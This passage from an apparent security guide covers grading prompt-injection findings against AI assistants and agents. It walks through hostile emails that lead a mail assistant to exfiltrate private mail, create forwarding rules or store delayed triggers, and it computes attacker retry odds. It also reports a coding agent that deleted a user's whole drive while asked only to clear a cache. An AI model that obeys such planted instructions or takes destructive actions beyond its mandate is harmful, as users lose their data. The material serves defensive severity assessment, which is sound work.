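| V2, extracted system prompt | None | Microsoft doesn't consider extraction a vulnerability | HackerOne: Low or High. 0DIN: Medium in its overview |
| V3, private mail sent out | Critical | The attacker takes another user's data without a click | HackerOne: Medium to Critical, depending on which of its examples applies. 0DIN: High, or Severe if the theft crosses tenants |
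| V4, private mail leaked through a link | Important | The same theft needs a click | HackerOne and 0DIN: possibly the same as V3, since their published tiers don't mention clicks |
| V5, forwarding rule | Critical | The rule sends out another user's mail without a click | HackerOne: High, as a change to another user's settings |

V5 is Critical even if graders disagree about whether creating a mail rule is a "privileged action". The rule also sends the user's mail to the attacker, and Microsoft grades that theft Critical by itself.

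V3 has the widest range under HackerOne's guidance. It is Medium if the grader follows the example of sensitive information about another user, and High if the grader considers the disclosure broad. HackerOne also tells customers to assign "high or critical payouts" to prompt injections that leak private data. A company that adopts these criteria should choose one rule for stolen mail before the first report arrives.

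The most serious category in Google's programme, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, is attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact", which closely matches V5. Particle News reports that Google gives an example almost identical to V3, in which an injection summarises a victim's emails and sends them to an attacker.

### When the attacker affects only their own session

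Google excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounty programme partly because they typically affect the user's own session and their impact on other users is hard to assess, according to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. For example, a user who tricks the assistant into insulting them has overridden its instructions without harming anyone else.

Microsoft's older bug bar for online services rates cross-site scripting Low, rather than dismissing it, when victims have to enter the hostile code themselves. Attackers sometimes persuade people to do that, and they could also persuade someone to paste a hostile prompt into an assistant, so Low is a sensible grade for that attack too. If a link can open the assistant with the hostile prompt already entered and submitted, the victim only has to click, and a theft of the victim's mail would be Important under Microsoft's AI bug bar.

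An attack in the user's own session can also harm the company that runs the product. Kroll describes a retailer's app where customers upload a photo of a receipt and a model processes the refund. Suppose a customer adds text to the receipt that makes the model approve a refund for something they never bought. The retailer loses money, even though the customer used only their own account and no other user lost data.

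Microsoft's two prompt-injection grades don't cover this case, because both require harm involving another user. Some bounty rules are broader. OpenAI accepts reports of its agents performing prohibited actions on its own website at scale, and Google's programme, according to Briefly, covers attacks that enable server-side features without authorisation. A maker should therefore ask whether anyone other than the attacker, including the maker itself, loses something.

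### When two low findings combine

Suppose a team has two open findings against the mail assistant. A hostile email can change the assistant's answers, and the mail program loads images from any web address. The team graded both Low because neither exposes data by itself. Together they make a Critical finding, because they allow the attack described above, in which the assistant puts private mail into an image's address and the program sends it to the attacker.

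YesWeHack's *Testing AI-powered systems at scale via Bug Bounty, part 2* reports that the platform has validated attack chains across multiple bounty programmes in which a model connected to tools became the way in, with critical consequences for the business. 0DIN rates a multi-step injection High if it has a real-world consequence. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks lets a reviewer raise a grade when a jailbreak links with other open findings and the combined risk is materially worse.

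Opening a third finding for the chain, graded by its final consequence and linked to the other two, is clearer than changing both original grades to Critical. Changing both would be misleading, because the team would appear to have two critical flaws when fixing either one would stop the attack. When the team repairs one part, it can close the third finding and leave the other part at Low.

The grader also has to check that each step in the chain is necessary. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker extracts a system prompt that forbids code execution, then uses a prompt injection to get around that rule and run code. If the injection would have worked without the extracted prompt, the extraction only saved the attacker time and doesn't belong in the chain. A simple test is to repeat the attack without the step in question.

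Teams can't test every combination of open findings, but they can start with the pairs most likely to matter. An injection lets an attacker control what the assistant does, so the first pairs to test are an injection plus any finding that gives the assistant private data, a way to send data out or a more powerful tool.

### When a stored instruction acts later

Many assistants can remember information between conversations. Suppose a hostile email makes the mail assistant store an instruction to send the attacker a copy of the mail whenever the user asks about invoices. The assistant gives a normal summary that day. Two weeks later, the user asks about an unpaid invoice in a new conversation, and the assistant sends the mail to the attacker.

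Under Microsoft's AI bug bar, this finding is Critical for the same reason as V3. The delay doesn't make the theft less severe, and asking about an invoice is ordinary use. A tester who looks only at the first conversation will see no harm, but can prove the finding by deleting the original email, starting a new conversation and asking the question that triggers the instruction. If the mail still goes out, the stored note alone is causing the attack.

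The trigger can affect how easily the attack succeeds. Many users will eventually ask about an invoice, but an instruction triggered by an unusual phrase may never run. A rare trigger makes harm less likely but doesn't reduce the damage if the phrase does occur. But an attacker may be able to supply the phrase, for example in a second email.

Graders disagree more when the tester has shown that the note persists but hasn't made it do anything harmful. Microsoft's AI bug bar has no grade for such a note. But under its Windows rules, Microsoft rates lasting changes to user data Important in common scenarios, and an assistant's memory is arguably user data. Google pays at most $5,000, according to Particle News, for "context manipulation", which appears to be its category for lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment. That is a quarter of its maximum for unauthorised actions.

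Moderate seems a fair starting grade for a stored instruction with no demonstrated harm. The attacker has gained lasting influence over the assistant, which is more than V1 offers, but hasn't yet taken or changed anything of value. The grade should rise once someone shows that the instruction can trigger a tool or leak data in a later conversation.

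## How do an agent's autonomy and tools change the grade?

V5, the forwarding rule, is possible only because the mail assistant can change the mailbox's settings. Some assistants can only read, while others act for hours without supervision, remember earlier conversations and pass work to other agents. OWASP designed its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to account for these differences. It starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adds an amount for the agent's capabilities.

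Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 of OWASP's AIVSS on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. Version 0.8 appears to be the latest as of early October 2026. Version 1.0 was due in 2026, according to AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025).

OWASP justifies the system with the example of a database flaw that has a CVSS score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but much worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) finds that CVSS 4.0 does not capture how easily hostile instructions can hijack an agent's skill or how much more dangerous the skill becomes when combined with others.

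### The ten factors

A scorer gives each of ten factors a value of 0, 0.5 or 1. The definitions below condense OWASP's rubric.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical tasks | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can write, within tight limits | Broad and powerful, such as cloud administration |
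| Natural language | Plays no part in control | Used for search and answers | Directly drives plans and tool use |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Uses broad signals to make decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Limited variation with strict guardrails | High variation with weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
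| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited changes of role | Takes on roles or crosses tenants as it runs |
| Multiple agents | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination among agents |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

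It isn't always clear whether a factor describes the agent or the particular attack. The general scale measures whether the agent has a characteristic. But in one of OWASP's worked examples, where an attacker plants hostile code in a library that agents use, OWASP gives natural language a 0 because it plays no role in the attack, even though the agent may take instructions in ordinary English. Two scorers who read the rubric differently could give the same finding quite different totals.

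Some factors also do little to distinguish one finding from another. OWASP gives opacity the maximum score of 1 in all ten of its worked examples, and autonomy a 1 in nine. Every factor has equal weight, so poor logging can raise an agent's score as much as the ability to act without approval.

### Calculating the score

The scorer adds up the factors and uses two formulas:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

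score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The uplift fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published working exploit code or a detailed walkthrough, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP recommends 0.97 by default because many attacks on agents are plain text, which an attacker can copy without programming.

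The mitigation factor is 1.00 if defences are absent or ineffective and 0.83 if they are incomplete, hard to enforce or untested against realistic attacks. It is 0.67 if they are effective, tested and consistently enforced. The default is 1.00, so an organisation has to show that its defences work before it can lower the score.

Two OWASP examples show how differently the formula treats high and low CVSS scores. In the tool-misuse example, an attacker types hostile instructions into an agent on the internet, and the agent uses its code-generation tools to infect internal systems. In the goal-manipulation example, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant until the assistant gives inaccurate answers, without alerting its monitoring software.

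| Step | Tool misuse | Goal manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 score | 9.4 | 2.1 |
| Gap to 10 | 0.6 | 7.9 |
| Factor sum | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| Uplift | 0.6 × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.52 | 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98 |
| AIVSS score | 9.9 | 7.1 |

Tool misuse stays Critical, and goal manipulation rises from Low to High. When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises restricting the agent instead of concentrating on a patch. The owner could shorten its memory, remove tools or require more human approval. This advice is useful for V5, which has no faulty line of code. It is harder to follow in the goal-manipulation example, where the assistant has no relevant tools to remove and much of the uplift comes from natural language, non-determinism and opacity.

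### The mail assistant with and without its tools

Scoring V5 with AIVSS first requires a CVSS 4.0 score. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyses Google's protocol for payments by AI agents and gives a similar attack a score of 8.3. In one version, hostile text in a shop's catalogue leads a shopping agent to prepare a payment authorisation that the user never intended. The attacker needs no account, user interaction is Passive, and the impact on integrity is High for both the agent and the system it affects.

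That figure is only a stand-in for V5. The vector leaves out the loss of confidential mail, and including it would tend to raise the score. But the vector also rates damage to the agent's own integrity High, whereas the version 4.0 vector for V3 rated it Low.

A read-only assistant can't create a forwarding rule, so V5 doesn't apply to it. The hostile email can still alter an answer, as in V1. That finding scores 5.3 under CVSS 4.0, with Passive interaction and a single Low impact on integrity.

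For the read-only assistant, a reasonable scorer might give 0.5 each to natural language, context, non-determinism, opacity and persistence, and 0 to the rest. A fully autonomous assistant that remembers past conversations and controls the whole mailbox might get 1 for autonomy, tools and each of those five factors except opacity, which stays at 0.5. It still uses one fixed account, works alone and can't modify itself. The table also includes an otherwise identical assistant that asks for approval before every action.

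| Assistant | What the attack does | CVSS | Factor sum | Uplift | AIVSS | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Alters an answer | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.14 | 6.4 | Medium |
| Asks before every action | Creates the rule if the user approves | 8.3 | 5.5 | 0.91 | 9.2 | Critical |
| Fully autonomous | Creates the rule | 8.3 | 6.5 | 1.07 | 9.4 | Critical |

The final scores are in a sensible order because CVSS alone had already put the two assistants 3.0 points apart, not because of the agent factors. The read-only assistant gets a larger uplift than the fully autonomous one since its lower CVSS score leaves more room for an increase.

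The AIVSS formula adds the most to the scores of the least damaging flaws. OWASP calls an agent's capabilities a "force multiplier", but a multiplier would add the most to the scores of the most damaging flaws.

The formula also counts tools twice. OWASP tells scorers to rate the CVSS impact on subsequent systems by everything the agent can reach through its tools, and then to score the tools as a separate factor. In the database example, a scorer who considers what the agent could do with email may have raised the CVSS score before reaching the ten factors.

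Asking for approval lowers V5 by only 0.2. If the organisation also treats the approval step as a strong mitigation, the score drops from 9.2 to 6.2. Nearly all of the approval step's effect therefore depends on whether the scorer counts it as a mitigation. The larger reduction is justified only if the approval request accurately describes the forwarding rule.

### How many findings become Critical

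The following table shows all ten of OWASP's worked examples, each with a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation.

| Risk in the example | CVSS 4.0 | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4, Critical | 9.0 | 9.9, Critical |
| Access control violation | 8.7, High | 8.0 | 9.7, Critical |
| Cascading failures | 7.1, High | 8.0 | 9.4, Critical |
| Exploited orchestration agent | 9.4, Critical | 9.5 | 10.0, Critical |
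| Identity impersonation | 7.4, High | 7.5 | 9.3, Critical |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8, Medium | 7.5 | 8.9, High |
| Interaction with critical systems | 6.9, Medium | 7.5 | 9.2, Critical |
| Supply chain | 9.3, Critical | 6.5 | 9.7, Critical |
| Untraceability | 5.3, Medium | 6.5 | 8.3, High |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1, Low | 6.5 | 7.1, High |

CVSS rates three of the examples Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. OWASP chose these examples to illustrate serious risks, so the proportions don't predict the grades for an ordinary week's reports. But the AIVSS formula would raise the grades similarly for any set of findings with such high factor sums.

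Even at 6.5, the lowest factor sum in the examples, CVSS scores from 1.8 become High and those from 7.2 become Critical, so almost all of CVSS's High band moves into Critical. A one-point difference in CVSS shrinks to less than 0.4, so the grade depends less on what the attacker can do and more on the kind of agent.

A flaw with no impact has a CVSS score of 0, but the formula raises it to 6.3, near the top of Medium, when the factor sum is 6.5. With 7.65, the average factor sum of the ten examples, the score becomes 7.4, which is High. A leaked system prompt with nothing secret in it could score this high merely because it belongs to a powerful agent. OWASP could prevent this by giving no uplift when the CVSS score is 0, but harmless findings with very low scores would still rise steeply.

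Some of the increases seem right, though at least one may be correcting a CVSS score that was too low to begin with. In the critical-systems example, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to a water-treatment agent, which shuts down a city's supply. The CVSS score is 6.9, and few people would call this a Medium problem. But OWASP's vector records no impact on any subsequent system, even though the agent controls pumps and dosing equipment. If a scorer treated that equipment as a separate system, the CVSS score would rise without any agent factors.

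### Mitigation and the CVSS floor

OWASP calls the CVSS score a "baseline risk floor" to which agent capabilities add, but the final score can fall below it because the mitigation factor multiplies the whole total, including the CVSS part. With strong mitigation, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 and no agent factors drops to 6.3.

The mitigation factor also caps the grade. The highest score before mitigation is 10, so a finding with partial mitigation can score at most 8.3, which rules out Critical, and one with strong mitigation can score at most 6.7, which also rules out High. With partial mitigation, eight of OWASP's ten examples would be High and two would be Medium, while with strong mitigation all ten would be Medium.

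That gives whoever assesses the defences a lot of influence. A team under pressure to release could remove every Critical grade by describing its injection filter as partial mitigation. OWASP's definition makes this fairly easy, because a defence can count as partial even if nobody has tested it against realistic attacks.

The mitigation factor could instead apply only to the uplift, so that the final score would never fall below the CVSS score. Strong mitigation would then lower the goal-manipulation example from 7.1 to 5.4, but the tool-misuse example only from 9.9 to 9.8. A scorer who believes a defence reduces the underlying damage could record that separately with CVSS's Environmental metrics.

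### Who counts as the user

Two of the CVSS scores in the examples also look wrong. In the goal-manipulation example, OWASP sets User Interaction to Active because "the attacker must engage in a dialogue". FIRST defines this metric as participation by a human user other than the attacker, so the attacker's typing doesn't count. The tool-misuse example also uses Active without an explanation, though the attacker enters the instructions and the description mentions no other user. OWASP applies the metric correctly in its impersonation example, where the victim, a chief executive, has to respond to a deepfake.

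Changing User Interaction to None raises the goal-manipulation example's CVSS 4.0 score from 2.1 to 6.3 and its AIVSS score from 7.1 to 8.6, so the uplift falls from 5.0 to 2.3. Most of the corrected score therefore comes from CVSS, although OWASP presents the example as a case where the agent's capabilities, not the technical flaw, are the main source of risk.

The tool-misuse example is OWASP's main illustration of a powerful agent misusing its tools. Its corrected CVSS score is already 10.0, the maximum, so the ten factors together add nothing.

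### Limits that OWASP acknowledges

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal. They rank findings, but the step from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. OWASP tells users not to average scores across findings and to treat two scores in the same band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equivalent.

The same caution applies to the AIVSS formula, which subtracts the CVSS score from 10 and multiplies the result, as though the gap were a measurable amount of remaining risk. CVSS 4.0 scores come from a ranking, and nobody has shown that an agent with half the possible factors carries half the remaining risk.

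OWASP calls the lowest mitigation value, 0.67, provisional. Its contributors agreed on the value while designing the framework, and OWASP plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their defences work. OWASP also says that AIVSS scores aren't directly comparable to CVSS scores, although both systems use the same four severity bands. This is awkward for a security team, because its tracking software may apply the same rule to "Critical" findings from both. OWASP is also developing a decision-tree approach based on SSVC to use alongside the scores.

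Scores from different versions of AIVSS aren't comparable either. Version 0.5 of OWASP's document included goal-driven planning among its ten factors but not natural language. Aviv and colleagues used version 0.5, averaging the CVSS score and the factor sum, then applying the two multipliers. Their poisoned shopping agent had a CVSS score of 8.3 and a factor sum of 6.5, which gave 7.2. The version 0.8 formula gives 9.4 for the same two numbers. An attack that reuses a payment authorisation, with a CVSS score of 8.9 and a factor sum of 4.0, rises from 6.3 (Medium) to 9.3 (Critical) under the same change of formula.

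### An independent test of agreement

Aviv and colleagues also ran what appears to be the only independent test of whether people apply AIVSS consistently. One rater scored 48 threats to the payment protocol, eight of which reached High in at least one kind of deployment. Eight other people from universities and industry then each rated the same five of these threats, plus one of two sets of ten. They chose the CVSS metrics and agent factors, and the researchers worked out the severity band from their answers.

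The raters' answers led to the original band in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%). Pairs of raters agreed on the band 92.3% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. With only 25 threats in the sample, its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98.

This agreement is much better than what Wunder and colleagues found for individual CVSS metrics, but Aviv and colleagues compared final bands, so two raters could disagree about several metrics and still count as agreeing. Their raters also worked through two practice examples and had extra rules, such as counting non-determinism only if a language model's decision contributed to the attack's success. OWASP could usefully adopt that rule, because it makes clear that the factor concerns the attack and not just the agent.

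The study measured agreement between raters, not accuracy, and it used version 0.5. No independent test of the version 0.8 formula appears to have been published yet. Such a test would have to measure more than agreement, because raters will easily agree on the band if the formula makes most findings Critical. It would be more informative to have experienced responders rank real incidents by harm, and then check whether AIVSS reproduces their order better than CVSS 4.0 alone.

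Until then, the ten factors are more useful as a checklist than as a score. A team can grade V5 by its consequence, publish the CVSS vector and list the relevant capabilities beside them, such as "changes settings without approval" and "keeps memory across sessions". OWASP recommends a new assessment whenever an agent gets new tools, models, memory or connections to other systems. The team can use the list to see what to compare.

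### A deleted drive and no attacker

An agent can also misuse its tools without any attacker. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (December 2025) covered a user's Reddit complaint about Antigravity, Google's programming environment, in which an AI agent can write code and run commands on the user's computer.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D*, Google's Antigravity agent was trying to clear a project's cache, a folder of temporary files, on 27 November 2025. It ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, a Windows command that deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The command targeted the whole D: drive instead of the cache folder. The user said attempts to recover the files largely failed, and Google said it was aware of the report and investigating.

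TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* adds that the agent was in Turbo mode, which lets it run commands without asking first. TechRadar calls the user a developer, but the OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025), which carries an AI-generated summary, describes a photographer who was not a developer. The accounts agree on the main facts, but all of them rely on the same user's report.

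This case fits the definition of tool misuse because the user authorised the agent to clear a cache, not erase a drive. OWASP includes almost the same accident in its tool-misuse scenarios, where an agent interprets "clear cache" as an instruction to delete the root directory, and cites The Register's coverage. But OWASP's worked score for tool misuse involves an attacker, so it doesn't show how to grade the accident.

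CVSS and Microsoft's AI bug bar have a similar problem because both assume an attacker. AIVSS requires a CVSS score. If a scorer entered 0 because there was no attacker, the result would depend entirely on the ten factors, and the loss of the drive would not affect it.

OWASP's untraceability example offers one way around this. In it, a development mistake causes agents to keep incomplete logs, and OWASP scores the flaw as though the attacker were an ordinary user with a low-level account. The same method would produce a score for the deleted drive, but it would wrongly treat the victim as the attacker.

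A better first step is to ask whether an attacker could cause the same deletion. If hidden text in a downloaded project could make the agent run the same command, the missing restriction on deletion is a security flaw that CVSS can score. Under version 3.1, with High impacts on integrity and availability and Scope Unchanged, the score is 7.1 or 9.1, depending on the Attack Vector and User Interaction values, as with other attacks on coding assistants. The reports about the D: drive don't describe such an attack, so a tester would still have to demonstrate it on a machine with no valuable data.

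If no attacker can trigger the deletion, the maker still needs to grade the accident. The grader can rate the consequence in the same way, by how much the user lost and whether anyone can restore it. The grader can then consider how ordinary the triggering request was, instead of the attacker's effort. Here the request was a routine one to clear a cache, and the agent destroyed files far outside the project without a warning. High seems the lowest defensible grade, and Critical is reasonable if the maker can reproduce the deletion from similar requests.

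An accident that empties a user's drive causes that user the same loss as an attack would. An attacker can choose victims and repeat the damage, which is a good reason to expect more total harm from attacks, but that concerns likelihood and therefore risk, so it doesn't justify a lower severity grade for the accident. Turbo mode isn't a strong reason for a lower grade either, because the user accepted that the agent would run commands without asking but never had the chance to refuse this one.

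A victim's grade is only a claim until someone checks it. Another user reported in *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, that Antigravity had wiped a C: drive on 21 July 2026. The user labelled the incident "P1 - Critical", but no one appears to have confirmed the account. Google would need the agent's logs to find out whether the two deletions had the same cause and whether the files the agent had read contained any hostile text.

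Software outside the model could block any deletion outside the project folder unless the user approves the exact path. That restriction would stop both the accident and the attack, so they belong in one finding if findings are grouped by fix. The finding should be graded by the worse case the maker can demonstrate, and whoever records it should note that the reported losses happened without a known attacker.

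## How should a finding that works only some of the time be graded?

V1 to V5 are graded as if each attack works reliably, but many real injections work only some of the time. A tester might send the hostile email in V3 a hundred times and receive the private mail only once. The grader then has to decide whether the finding is still Critical.

### Why the same text works once and then fails

A language model calculates a probability for every next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that, after reading the hostile email, the model gives a 1% chance to a token that starts a search for private mail, and most of the remaining 99% to tokens that start an ordinary summary. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so one unlikely choice near the beginning can lead to the whole theft. Developers can make the software always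 pick the most likely token, but tiny rounding differences between runs can still change which token it picks when two are almost equally likely.

Conditions also change between attempts. Another user's inbox contains different messages, the user may word the request differently, and the maker may have updated the model or its filters. An attack that failed because of a random choice may work if the attacker tries again, but an email that a filter blocked for its wording will keep failing until the attacker rewrites it.

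### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal. It means little without the details of the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has at least three published rates:

- Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report 0.5% from a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models.
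- The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives 4.7% for one "very strong" attack in a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm that also ran the contest.
- Anthropic measured 8.0% in a browser, using an automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment. Improved safeguards reduced this to 1.4%.

These figures don't contradict each other. The contest rate includes every clumsy first try, while the benchmark uses strong attacks.

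The measured success rate also depends on the attack's goal. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), contestants had to hijack the agent without the user noticing, so an attack that stole data but left a trace in the agent's answer would count as a failure, although a grader would still care about the theft. In tests for the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan chose goals that the agent could achieve in a single turn. V3 may be harder, because the assistant has to find the mail and then send it.

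Changing a model's settings can raise or lower an attack's success rate. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 with and without extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering. With extended thinking on, the rate fell from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but rose from 17.8% to 31.5% in a browser.

Finally, the success rate depends on whether the attacker adapts. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes small models that researchers trained to resist injections. Off-the-shelf attacks worked in less than 0.5% of attempts, but attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers chose those tasks because they were known to be vulnerable, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

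In a direct attack such as V2, the attacker can also adapt within one conversation. Cisco tested this on 15 models, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). The success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from the low single digits with one message to nearly 25% over several turns. Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better over several turns than in single messages, so a longer conversation doesn't always help the attacker.

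### What happens when the attacker tries again

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), the attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 100, and 95% in 300. The attacker may not have to send a new email for each attempt. If a hostile email stays in the inbox and the assistant rereads it for each daily summary, every reading is another attempt, and the chance of at least one success reaches 26% after 30 readings.

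An attacker can also try the attack once on each of many people. With p = 0.5%, an attacker who sends one message to 10,000 inboxes can expect to steal 50 mailboxes, even if the attempts aren't independent. The expected number is the same whether every inbox has a 0.5% chance on each reading or 0.5% of users have a setting that makes the attack work every time. The difference matters to an attacker who wants one particular person's mail, because retrying would eventually work in the first case but would never work against most people in the second.

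This calculation has to count attacks rather than all tool calls. The tianpan.co post multiplies an 8% success rate by a million tool calls a day and gets 80,000 unauthorised transfers a day. That would be right only if hostile text preceded every call. If it preceded one call in 10,000, the expected number would be eight a day.

### Rates measured in 2026

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, gives some of the most detailed published figures. The results below are for the model with extended thinking.

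| Test | Attempts | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 28 scenarios | 1 or up to 15 | 0.2% for one attempt, 2.0% within 15 | Not reported |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
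| Browser, 129 scenarios | 10 per scenario | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | No successes |

The Gray Swan benchmark uses 1,130 contestant-written attacks that worked well across several models. In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker was Shade, Gray Swan's automated tool, and the safeguards were probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions. In the browser tests, professional testers supplied the attacks, and the safeguards also included a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

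An average can hide large differences between scenarios. In the computer-use test, the attack succeeded in 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%), and all 15 successes came from the same scenario. The attack worked 7.5% of the time in that scenario and never worked in the other 13.

This clustering also makes the formula for repeated attempts unreliable. The next table applies the formula to published single-attempt rates and compares the results with what testers measured. The Claude Opus 5 rows show rates without added safeguards. The Opus 4.5 figures are from The Decoder, and the rest are from Anthropic.

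| Model and test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 1 of 14 (7%) |

The formula overestimates the attacker's chances in every row, because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. It can also overestimate them when attempts reuse one trick, because those attempts can fail together. Help Net Security reports that one automated tool produced 7,132 working attacks against a small model, but many may have been rewordings of a few techniques. A model that resists one of those techniques may resist hundreds of its rewordings. The formula can underestimate the attacker's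 chances when the attacker learns from each failure, since later attempts are then more likely to succeed.

Comparisons between models are even less certain. In August 2026, OpenAI published average success rates for indirect injections of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Luna looks the most robust by this measure. The order is reversed on the Gray Swan benchmark, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

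An automated attacker's results can depend on which models it was trained against. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models, so Shade's attacks may be weaker against others. Anthropic's coding test used a version of Shade trained against earlier models, and one trained against Opus 5 might do better.

Readers also need to check whether a rate covers one attempt or several. In November 2026, attackers broke Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL on 11.4% of attempts in a public contest listed in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the same model's rate on Gray Swan's injection benchmark was 94.3% within 15 attacks. The attacks differ, but the number of attempts could explain most of the gap, since 15 independent attempts with an 11.4% chance each would succeed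 at least once 84% of the time.

### What a benchmark can tell a grader

A benchmark measures how well a model resists a collection of attacks, while a grader rates one injection that someone has already found to work. That injection may succeed half the time even though Opus 5's average rate in coding is 0.56%, and the reporter probably submitted it because it worked unusually well. A low average suggests that such injections are hard to find, but it's no reason to lower the grade of one that has been found.

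The grader therefore has to run the reported text in the actual product, with its normal tools and filters. Benchmarks still help in planning those runs. They show that a few failed attempts prove little, and that the grader should try more than one inbox or task because the successes may all come from one.

Even when no attack succeeds in testing, the true success rate may be above zero. No attack succeeded in 1,290 browser attempts with Anthropic's full safeguards. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the result would rule out success rates above about 0.23% with 95% confidence. But the attempts covered only 129 scenarios, and the same calculation applied to scenarios shows only that at most about 2.3% of similar ones are vulnerable.

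### When detection stops the attacker

Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of alerting someone who then blocks the attacker permanently. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that the attacker succeeds before the block is:

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

Detection stops the attacker from raising the 17% chance of success by trying more often. Without it, repeated attempts would almost certainly succeed eventually. But an attacker whose email address is blocked can open another, so mail filters would have to recognise the attack itself, including reworded versions.

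A rate limit delays the attacker but may not prevent success. If an account can send an assistant only 20 messages a day, 300 attempts take 15 days, or one day with 15 accounts. A rate limit works better if the maker also investigates accounts that keep reaching the limit.

These protections should affect severity only if the maker builds them into every copy of the product. An unusually attentive security team lowers one customer's risk, but the same attack may go unnoticed elsewhere.

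### Four ways to include the rate in a grade

A grader can ignore the success rate and grade the worst outcome anyone has demonstrated. Microsoft's AI bug bar comes close to this, since its table lists consequences without success rates. The grade then stays the same when a model update changes the rate, and a researcher doesn't need hundreds of runs to report a serious theft. But an attack that worked once in 100,000 tries gets the same grade as one that works every time.

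A scorer using CVSS 3.1 can also set Attack Complexity to High, which lowers V3 from 9.3 to 7.5. In CVSS 4.0, Attack Requirements fits better, because depending on a model's random choices is like having to win a race condition. Both metrics have only two values, so they can't distinguish a 40% success rate from a 0.01% one.

A programme can also require a minimum success rate. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts third-party prompt injections only if the behaviour is "reproducible at least 50% of the time". This keeps reviewers from spending days trying to repeat a fluke and encourages researchers to refine their attacks before reporting them.

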